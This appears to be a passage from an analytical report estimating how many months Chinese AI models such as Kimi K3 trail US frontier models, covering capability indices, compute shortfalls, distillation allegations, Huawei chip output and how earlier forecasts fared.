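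K3's position is more similar on the two indices than the lags suggest. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. On Epoch AI's index, K3 is again almost level with Opus 4.8, at 157.3 points to 157.7. The indices differ mainly in when a US model first reached that level. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.8 set no record because GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 almost three months earlier.

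GPT-5.4 Pro is one of OpenAI's costlier "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer. Without the Pro models, K3's nearest US neighbours on ECI would be GPT-5.4, from 5 March, and GPT-5.5, from 23 April, and the lag would be 2.8 to 4.4 months instead of 4.4 to 5.3. Much of the spread therefore comes from the choice of US models, and the rest from the choice of tests. The Pro models should count when estimating what US developers could build by a given date, but might reasonably be left out when comparing models at ordinary prices.

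On both indices, the trend lines give longer lags than the neighbouring models do, because K3 scored above the earlier Chinese trend. scaling01 fitted straight lines to ECI but S-shaped curves to the Artificial Analysis index, which cannot exceed 100. scaling01 had only a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for K3. The later score of 157.3 still falls between the same two US models, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months does not change.

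scaling01 had also predicted K3's ECI from its Artificial Analysis score, using a formula fitted to older models. The prediction was 158.3, only one point too high. This is further evidence that the two indices measure much the same thing, even though they imply different lags.

scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and ECI as the better measure of general capability. That seems right, and it makes about five months the best single estimate for K3 at its release.

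### Why a percentage is not a lag

Bloomberg Intelligence expresses the gap as a percentage. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10–15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that it fell to around 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

The lag in months did not necessarily halve along with the percentage gap between June and September, because it also depends on how fast scores are rising. Suppose the best US model scores 90 on some index and the best Chinese model 87.3, a gap of 3%. If the US score has been rising by one point a month, the Chinese model is 2.7 months behind. If progress has slowed to a tenth of a point a month because the tests are nearly solved, it is 27 months behind.

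On ECI, DeepSeek-V2 was three points behind the best US model in May 2024 and about as capable as GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old. In July 2026, K3 was five points behind the best US model but only about five months behind. The gap grew in points but shrank by more than half in months because the US frontier was moving much faster. According to Epoch AI, non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, less than half the later rate.

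The percentage gap between models' scores also tends to shrink as scores approach the maximum. If the leader scores 90 out of 100 and the follower 87.3, the gap is only 3%, but the follower makes 27% more errors. Conversely, the gap between the same models quadrupled when Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in October. Bloomberg Intelligence's series is still useful for seeing the direction of change if its tests stay the same and don't become too easy.

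### Objections to the indices

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is open to criticism because it relies partly on secret tests such as PortBench. However, Epoch AI's index gives nearly the same lag with a different set of tests, so the estimate does not seem to depend on PortBench. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train more aggressively for public ones. Leaving out private tests can therefore understate the gap, and Epoch AI warns that its own index may do so.

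Equal weights for each subject are also hard to defend on principle. In the evaluation of V4 Pro, abstract puzzles counted as much as all of software engineering, and few companies would value them equally. scaling01 argues that nobody should choose weights by hand and that ECI relies less on such choices. But ECI doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because subjects with more benchmarks have more influence on it. The weights change the estimated gap by a month or two. On CAISI's separate scale for hacking, for example, GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier than it was overall.

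A deeper objection is that ability may not fit on one scale. The formula assumes that a better model has better odds on every task. CAISI rates Claude Opus 4.6 about 200 points above V4 Pro, which should give it three times V4 Pro's odds on every task, yet V4 Pro scored higher on all three mathematics tests. CAISI defends the simple formula by citing its "strong predictive performance", and most strong models are indeed strong in most subjects. But K3 could lag by five months overall while leading in web design and trailing by seven to nine months in research mathematics, so the lag for a particular skill is a better guide to that skill than the overall lag.

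The trends also rest on few data points. Epoch AI's US trend since 2024 uses 13 record-setting models, and a single developer's trend uses fewer. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year with Claude Mythos Preview in the data and 18 without it, and had to convert that model's score from Anthropic's own version of the index. The average lag over several years is much more reliable than any recent change in it.

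#### Models that nobody outside has seen

Epoch AI's second reason why its estimates may be too low is that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this when K3 appeared. US developers also test their models' safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the lag.

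Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 puts its ECI at about 161. The best public model at the time, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 156. If the staff already had the final version, the best US model in internal use was almost five points ahead of the best public one, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

The effect on K3's backward-looking lag is much smaller. That lag depends on when a US model first passed K3's level, and GPT-5.4 Pro did so publicly on 5 March, only nine days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. OpenAI presumably had GPT-5.4 Pro for some time before releasing it, but Moonshot must also have had K3 before July, so the published lag is too short only to the extent that US companies hold models back longer than Chinese ones. Unreleased models are a bigger problem for estimates of how far ahead the US is now, or of how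 long China will need to catch up.

Even a perfectly measured lag may not answer a policymaker's question. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out that some Chinese progress depends on US models and chips. They would rather know what the gap would look like if US companies slowed down. A six-month lag doesn't mean that Chinese developers would reach today's US level in six months without US models and chips.

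### Is the gap widening?

In autumn 2026, China Daily reported a record-low gap, but seven weeks later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Ahmed cited export controls, immature Chinese chip software and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Epoch AI's September data make it possible to check the period before that. The table compares some of the Chinese models that set a national record with the US trend line:

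| Chinese model | Release | ECI | When the US trend reached this level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | November 2024 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 144.8 | March 2025 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | August 2025 | 7.6 |
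| Qwen3.7 Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 5.1 |

The lag more than tripled between January 2025 and April 2026, then shrank by a third in three months. The initial increase fits CAISI's test results, which showed Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, a model from August 2025.

The trend in these numbers depends on the starting point. From R1 to K3, the Chinese record rose by about 12 ECI points a year, slower than the US rate of 14. From Kimi K2 Thinking to K3, it rose by 16 points a year. R1 is a high starting point for China because DeepSeek released it only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, when the US had little lead in the new method.

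China Daily quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been about two to three months behind since. A lag of two to three months fits R1 but none of the later models in the table. Two to three years is about twice the longest lag that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

Open-weight models' lag in hacking has shrunk since the start of 2025, according to UK AISI's figures in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But Epoch AI found that their overall lag grew slightly, from three months on average before October 2025 to four months in early 2026. That change is too small to mean much, and it isn't purely a change in China's position, because Meta's Llama models led the open-weight group for part of the earlier period.

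No comparable series covers the months since September, but the available scores suggest that the gap has widened. On the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, the top model's lead over the best Chinese models grew from about 12 points in October to 18 in early December. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in between, while MiniMax M4 only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro. On FrontierMath's hardest problems, US models had already pulled far ahead over the summer.

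K3's score gives a rough upper limit on the current lag. The US trend line reached K3's level in February, so the lag in early December would be just under ten months if no Chinese model had improved on K3. K3.1 Pro, Qwen4 Max and M4 are all newer, and at least one of them is probably better overall, so the lag is probably shorter. Ahmed's nine months is close to the longest lag consistent with Epoch AI's data.

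## Why a large chip gap goes with a lag of months

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026. Yet the best Chinese models have trailed the best US ones by only seven months on average since 2023, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out. The lag can be this short because the computing power behind the best models grows so quickly that a 25-fold shortfall amounts to little more than a year of growth. Chinese developers also have many more chips than Huawei makes, and they learn a good deal from US models.

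### Converting compute into time

Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A new method that halves the computation needed for a given result therefore counts the same as twice as many chips. Suppose the leader's effective compute and the follower's both grow by a factor g each year, and the follower always has k times less. The follower's lag is then the time in which effective compute grows k-fold:

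lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

A g of 13 would result, for example, if training runs grew about 4.3-fold a year and methods became three times as efficient. With k = 25:

ln(25) ÷ ln(13) = 3.22 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 15 months

The lag depends on the current value of g, which is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. If each point on the index always requires the same multiple of effective compute, then ln(g) also rose by 90%. A g of 13 before that date would have become 13^1.9, or about 130, and the lag would fall to eight months. A g of 130 is probably too high, because some of the gain came from models computing for longer before they answer rather than from better training. If g were only 6, the lag would be 22 months.

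The lag is much less sensitive to k. With g at 13, doubling or halving the shortfall changes the lag by only about three months, so even large errors in the chip estimates would not affect it much.

The formula assumes that ability depends only on effective compute and that both sides learn about new methods at the same time. Neither assumption is quite true, but the formula gives a starting estimate of 8 to 15 months, which is longer than the lag Epoch AI observes.

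### Nvidia chips in Chinese hands

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia overstates China's shortfall, because Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about one million Nvidia chips legally reached China in 2024, when Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Most of the Nvidia chips were weakened models, the H800 and H20. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of stronger ones.

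Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, though Washington restricted this further in November 2026. In July, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. If so, Moonshot may have trained K3 on one of Nvidia's best chips, and its disadvantage was mainly the number it could get.

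Estimates that count all the chips Chinese developers use give a smaller k. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It also reported that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as US companies on AI chips in 2025, and estimated that sanctions made their computing about 60% more expensive. The spending and cost figures together imply a shortfall of 4 × 1.6 = 6.4.

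However, companies train models, and countries don't. The same forecasters put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced computing power at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The table converts each of these shortfalls into a lag:

| Comparison | Shortfall (k) | Lag in months if g = 13 | Lag in months if g = 130 |
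|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output and Nvidia's, 2026 | 25 | 15 | 8 |
| MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Anthropic, 2025 | 10 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepSeek and OpenAI, about 2025 | 5–10 | 8–11 | 4–6 |
| Chinese and US spending, adjusted for price, 2025 | 6.4 | 9 | 5 |
| All advanced chips in China and in the US, 2024 | 5 | 8 | 4 |

Access to Nvidia chips could therefore explain most of the difference between the 15 months in the first row and the seven months that Epoch AI observed. But at the lower growth rate, the comparisons between companies still predict a longer lag than K3's five months.

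### How much one training run needs

A country's total chip output matters less for training a single model than one might expect. Cunningham estimates that pre-training K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot hasn't said how much data it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as for LongCat-2.0. Counting six operations per active parameter per token gives a similar figure, 2.2 × 10²⁵. In theory, 50,000 GB300s could complete the pre-training in about five days.

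The run would take 250,000 chip-days, so about 2,800 GB300s could finish it in three months. That many chips would be about 0.05% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. A company that can rent one medium-sized data centre can train a model like K3, whatever its country's share of the world's chips.

The run is this small because K3 is a very sparse mixture-of-experts model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, which it sends through 16 of its 896 experts. If all its parameters were active, the same run would have needed 27 times as much compute, which is more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4.

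Sparse models don't necessarily reduce the lag, because US developers can build them too. Epoch AI makes this point about all efficiency improvements. If a technique makes both sides' chips three times as productive, a tenfold shortfall is still tenfold. An improvement narrows the gap only if it helps Chinese developers more than US ones.

Scarcity could give Chinese developers such an advantage if it pushes them to take bigger risks on new methods. A failed experiment wastes less computing power when the runs are small, and DeepSeek has come up with several influential techniques. But testing a new method takes a lot of computing power, which the US companies have. They can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. It concludes that companies with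 more compute are, if anything, likely to innovate faster.

There is also little sign that K3 was unusually efficient. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have around 1.5 trillion parameters each. If that is right, K3 needed nearly twice as many parameters to reach roughly the level of Opus 4.8.

### Learning from published work

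A follower can copy a method without having to discover it. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, much more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as much. At g = 13, a tenfold shortfall would mean a lag of 11 months. But on Epoch AI's index, R1 scored between o1-preview, released four months earlier, and the full o1, released one month earlier. The formula fails here because the method was new and nobody had yet scaled it up much, so knowing that it worked helped more than having extra chips.

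Other fields have similar cases. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, while knowing only the outline of its design.

Copying still takes time, because a developer has to work out which details matter and then start a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader continues to improve. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do this if they could simply copy the results of US research.

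Methods also spread in both directions. Hsiao (2026), *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, gives several examples of American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The formula already assumes both sides have the same methods, so published research is mostly a reason the lag isn't longer than the formula predicts.

### Learning from the models themselves

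Distillation is more one-sided, because the developer with the weaker model has the most to learn from the stronger one. A developer can train its own model on a US model's answers. It can also use the US model to clean the training data or to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

#### The evidence that it happened

Anthropic published the most detailed allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax allegedly accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

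Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported attempts by seven Chinese developers. Alibaba's was by far the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic says Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning and used the transcripts to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

The US government and OpenAI have made similar accusations. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory calling distillation "the core" of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to CyberScoop. At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot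 had trained K3 on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*).

China's Ministry of Commerce calls the allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated an earlier ministry statement about K3 (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*), notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while also arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries. That reply doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, which distinguish the alleged campaigns from ordinary distillation.

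*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes several independent researchers who saw no evidence for the claims about K3, and some who credited its technical innovations. The article appeared in July, before Anthropic's and OpenAI's later accusations. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance only by distilling US models.

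Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. Outsiders can't inspect its account records. Still, the counts are specific, and three US agencies and OpenAI make similar claims. Large-scale distillation likely took place, but the evidence on how much it helped is much weaker.

#### How much it helped

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation on a leading Chinese model. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the original model nor the data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

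The Chinese developers probably collected enough data to matter. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. If Alibaba's exchanges were equally long, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output to teach reasoning to much smaller models. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected, but it doesn't quantify those gains in its report.

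DeepSeek's experiment also shows that distillation transfers some skills much more easily than others, so an estimate from a single test can be badly wrong. The 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 94.3% on the MATH test, against 97.3% for R1, but was 9 points behind R1 on the science questions of GPQA. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 92.8% on MATH but only 49.1% on GPQA, 22 points below R1.

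From a few cases like this, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. By the formula, a threefold saving shortens the lag by about five months at g = 13 and three months at g = 130, and a fivefold saving shortens it by about eight and four months. A developer with a tenfold compute shortfall and a threefold saving would be 5.6 months behind at g = 13, very close to K3's actual lag. This doesn't show that distillation explains K3's lag, because a developer with a 3.3-fold shortfall and no distillation would be equally far behind.

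Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only 37 days before K3. That was enough time to influence the last stages of K3's post-training, but not a whole pre-training run. Moonshot could have distilled older Claude models for longer.

The Decoder sees K3's weak results in hacking as a sign of distillation. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced attacks, so Claude's answers would teach a model little about them. That's plausible, but Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking. CNAS makes the same objection to inferring distillation from any pattern of strong and weak subjects. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also doesn't fit the theory well. The US agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, but GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

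### The extra lag from using only Chinese chips

The reasons so far apply to Chinese developers in general, most of whom still have some Nvidia chips. A developer limited to Chinese chips should be further behind, and LongCat-2.0 gives a first idea of how much further.

In place of an index score for LongCat-2.0, one can use the 149.2 points of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about the same size and got similar results in its developer's tests. K3, the best Chinese model of July 2026, has 157.3. At the US rate of 14 points a year, the difference is:

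(157.3 − 149.2) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

Both lags are measured along the US trend line, so they can be added. K3 was five months behind the US in mid-July, and LongCat-2.0 was another seven months behind K3, so LongCat-2.0 was about a year behind the US. The second lag depends on which Chinese model is best at the time. When Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 on 30 June, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was still Qwen3.7 Max, with 153.6 points, and LongCat-2.0 was only about four months behind it.

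The estimate may also overstate LongCat-2.0's capabilities. According to Cunningham, third-party benchmarks place it around Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is one of Google's cheaper models, not a flagship. If those results are more accurate than the developers' scores, the second lag is longer than estimated.

This lag is weak evidence about the chips, whatever its exact length. Meituan is a delivery company with less experience of training large models than DeepSeek or Moonshot, so a stronger developer might have done better with the same hardware. Meituan's training run was also less than half the size of K3's, by Cunningham's estimate, and that alone would account for about four months of the lag at g = 13. The most useful comparison is with V4 Pro, which DeepSeek probably pre-trained on Nvidia chips and which is just as far below K3 on the index as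 LongCat-2.0 is assumed to be. Most of the seven months would therefore have to come from something other than the make of chip.

#### A Kimi K3 on Huawei chips

Cunningham estimates that a strong developer would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) to train the same model on 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, compared with five days on 50,000 GB300s. Finishing in 30 days would take about 81,000 Ascends, while about 27,000 would be enough to finish in 90 days.

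The estimate assumes a training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its wide range reflects different assumptions about how well the chips are used and how much time the cluster loses to failures. The central figure implies that each Ascend averages about 113 trillion useful operations per second, counting time lost to interruptions, which is 11% of its 8-bit peak. The GB300 averages about 23% of its peak, so the tenfold difference comes partly from a faster chip and partly from better use of it. Nobody has published a run of this size on 950DTs, which only became available in late 2026.

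On its own, the final run would delay a model by only about six weeks. Experiments matter more, since Cunningham puts the final run at a fifth or less of a project's total computing. At exactly a fifth, with all the work on the same kind of chip:

| | Final run | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 GB300s | 5 days | 25 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days | 245 days |

The whole project would take about seven months longer on the Ascends. The actual delay could differ, since researchers also need time to think about their results and a developer could buy more chips. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends, available for much of a year, could support a mostly domestic project of this kind. Even 50,000 is about a sixth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

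At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a 950DT costs half as much as Nvidia's B300. It takes eight to ten 950DTs to match one B300 in training, and together they cost four to five times as much, so a developer with a fixed budget would get a quarter to a fifth as much training. That adds about seven months to the lag under the formula at g = 13, or nearly four at g = 130. The LongCat comparison gave a similar four to seven months, but neither estimate is precise enough for the agreement to mean much.

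Developers can avoid part of this burden by running small experiments on other chips they have, including older Nvidia ones. They could still truthfully describe a model as trained on Chinese chips if they used those chips only for its final training run. The lag of a model like LongCat-2.0 may therefore understate how far behind a developer would be with no Nvidia chips.

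## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many predictions about the gap between Chinese and US AI can now be checked. Since 2025, forecasts of how far Chinese models lag US models have mostly been off by a month or two, while forecasts of Huawei's chip output have been off by a factor of up to four.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs a date and a resolution rule, which states in advance what evidence will settle the question, before anyone can score it. "China will soon catch up" lacks both, but it could be restated as "On 31 December 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index will be less than six months behind the US trend line."

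Ideally, a forecast also has a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gave an event an 80% chance, the score is:

It happened: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

It did not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's score is the average over many questions. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average did worse than someone who always answered 50%. Most public forecasts about China don't include a probability, so we can only measure how far off they were. For chip counts, the ratio of the forecast to the actual number is more useful than the difference between them.

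A forecast should also beat a simple baseline. For the gap between models, the natural baseline is that the lag stays the same, which requires no knowledge of chips or AI. This is often hard to beat. Epoch AI once measured an average lag of three months between open-weight and closed models, and it measured four for early 2026, so the baseline was off by one month. The baseline did worse on hacking, where UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, according to NDTV. Using the midpoints of those ranges, the baseline overestimated the lag by two and a half months.

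### The lag between models

Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (June 2023) that fear of China should not stop the US from regulating AI. They concluded that China trailed by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were "at least two or three years behind".

The best US model at the time was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. With a steady two-year lag, a Chinese developer would have matched it in March 2025. By Epoch AI's measure, DeepSeek matched it in May 2024, after 14 months, so the estimate was at least ten months too long. Public benchmarks may somewhat overstate how good Chinese models are, but that is unlikely to explain a ten-month difference.

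Ding, who co-wrote the article, gave a shorter figure in an interview published the same month, *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* (2023), saying that Chinese developers had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3. The same lag for GPT-4 gives a date between September 2024 and March 2025, and the earlier end of that range was only four months too late. The lag measured on GPT-3 was a better guide than the researchers' general impression.

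The article's broader argument has held up better than its number. Toner, Xiao and Ding did not expect China to surge ahead, and the US has kept the lead on Epoch AI's index.

Two years later, estimates of the gap were much shorter. In June 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was three to six months behind, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. The best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index at the time was DeepSeek's May update of R1, which scored 2.4 points higher than the original. The US trend line had reached the original's level in mid-November 2024, and at 14 points a year it would have reached the update's level in mid-January 2025. China was therefore about five months behind, within the range Sacks gave.

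#### The China storyline in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, in April 2025. It explained in a later post that China trails the US by three to six months through 2028 in the scenario. Six record-setting Chinese models on Epoch AI's index came out between July 2025 and July 2026, and they were 4.1 to 7.6 months behind at release. Two were within the predicted range, and the other four exceeded it by less than two months.

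That looks good, but a baseline might have done equally well. The table applies four forecasts to the same six models:

| Forecast | Predicted lag in months | Average error in months |
|---|---|---|
| R1's lag at its release in January 2025 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| R1's lag when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Middle of the range in *AI 2027* | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| The previous model's lag, updated at each release | 2.2 to 7.6 | 1.3 |

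The AI Futures Project's scenario was far more accurate than assuming that R1's lag at release would last. But R1 had fallen further behind by April because time had passed, and assuming that the April lag would continue was just as accurate. The forecast in the last row has an unfair advantage because it uses information from after April 2025. The starting point matters a lot for a forecast a year or more ahead, and the lag on the day of an unusually strong release is a poor starting point.

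The scenario's predicted lag was roughly right, even though it overestimated the general pace of progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace the project predicted for 2025. For example, the project expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The grading does not cover China, but the slower pace might explain why the lags were a little longer than predicted. Progress predicted to take 4.5 months would take about seven months at 65% of the predicted pace, and the six Chinese models were 6.1 months behind on average.

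In the scenario, China begins to concentrate its computing power in 2026, until one national project has 10% of the world's total. This also looks wrong so far. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) expected a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so 10% would be four million. Huawei's large Horinger campus has about 81,000, and the cluster that DeepSeek reportedly plans in Inner Mongolia would have about 82,000. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax also still develop competing models.

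Traders on the prediction site Manifold gave a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research, in a small market called *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* that closes on 31 December 2026. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.008 if the answer is no and 0.83 if it is yes. One low score would be weak evidence of skill, since anyone who thought the idea absurd would score even better.

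Dean's forecast of computing power has had mixed results. Dean expected China to hold a roughly constant share of the world's AI computing power, about 12%, through 2027. In November 2025, *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cited an Epoch AI estimate of about 15%, which is reasonably close given how differently analysts count. But Dean expected all companies to produce a total of 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Epoch AI now expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. If Nvidia still had the 60% share that Dean gave it for 2024, the total would be about 38 million. This comparison is rough because the number of H100s that a newer chip is equivalent to depends on the number format.

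### Huawei's chip output

On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips. Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and IDC all put the year's actual number at 800,000 or slightly more, at least four times Kessler's upper limit.

Kessler did not specify whether the figure counted finished chips or the logic dies inside them. Counting dies would make the error worse. Patel and colleagues estimated that 653,000 of the year's 805,000 chips were 910Cs, which have two logic dies each. The rest were presumably 910Bs, which have one:

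653,000 × 2 + 152,000 × 1 ≈ 1.46 million dies

That is seven times Kessler's figure. The limit would be correct if it covered only chips made entirely from Chinese parts, because China made very little HBM in 2025, but the reported statement includes no such restriction.

In August 2025, a speech by Huawei executive Tao Jingwen gave another reason to doubt the low figure. Tao said that Huawei's cloud business had more than 238,000 Ascend cards in Guizhou province, with a total speed of 75.8 billion billion operations per second (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*). That is about 318 trillion per card, almost exactly the listed speed of a 910B. Huawei had installed these cards over several years, so they don't disprove an annual output of 200,000, but at that rate Guizhou alone would have held more than a year's production.

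The Commerce Department had an interest in a low forecast of Huawei's AI output, because it would suggest that the department's export controls were working. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) made that connection in its headline. But Kessler also warned Congress against "a false sense of security".

Other forecasts from 2025 covered the following year as well. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report on Huawei's production plans. The Council on Foreign Relations chose numbers that it considered very favourable to Huawei, to show that the company would still trail Nvidia. The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates, which are not final for 2026:

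| Forecaster | Claim | Epoch AI's estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 chips in 2025 | 800,000 | Too low by a factor of four |
| Reported target in Blablová and Rahman, July 2025 | 400,000 chips in 2025 | 800,000 | Too low by a factor of two |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 chips in 2025 | 800,000 | Right |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, without smuggling | About 1.27 million | Wrong |
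| Huawei's plan in RCR Wireless, 2025 | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 | 430,000 | Too high by 40% |
| Huawei's plan in RCR Wireless, 2025 | Up to 1.6 million dies in 2026 | About 3 million | Too low by nearly half |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2025 | 2 million chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | Too high by a third |

Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, each with two logic dies, for a total of three million dies. That total, rather than the number of chips, is the correct comparison for the planned 1.6 million dies.

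Patel and colleagues were right about 2025 and right that memory would limit production in 2026. They were wrong about the total because they left out the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Epoch AI's figures imply that, without smuggling, output would have been 750,000 units of the 950PR and only 520,000 chips with HBM, so output of chips with HBM would have fallen, as they predicted. Their forecast was therefore much more accurate for chips suited to training than for chips in general.

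The Council on Foreign Relations called 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate, but that number turned out to be about right. For 2026 the Council assumed too many chips, but it calculated that Huawei would have 4% of Nvidia's computing power, very close to Epoch AI's 3.8%.

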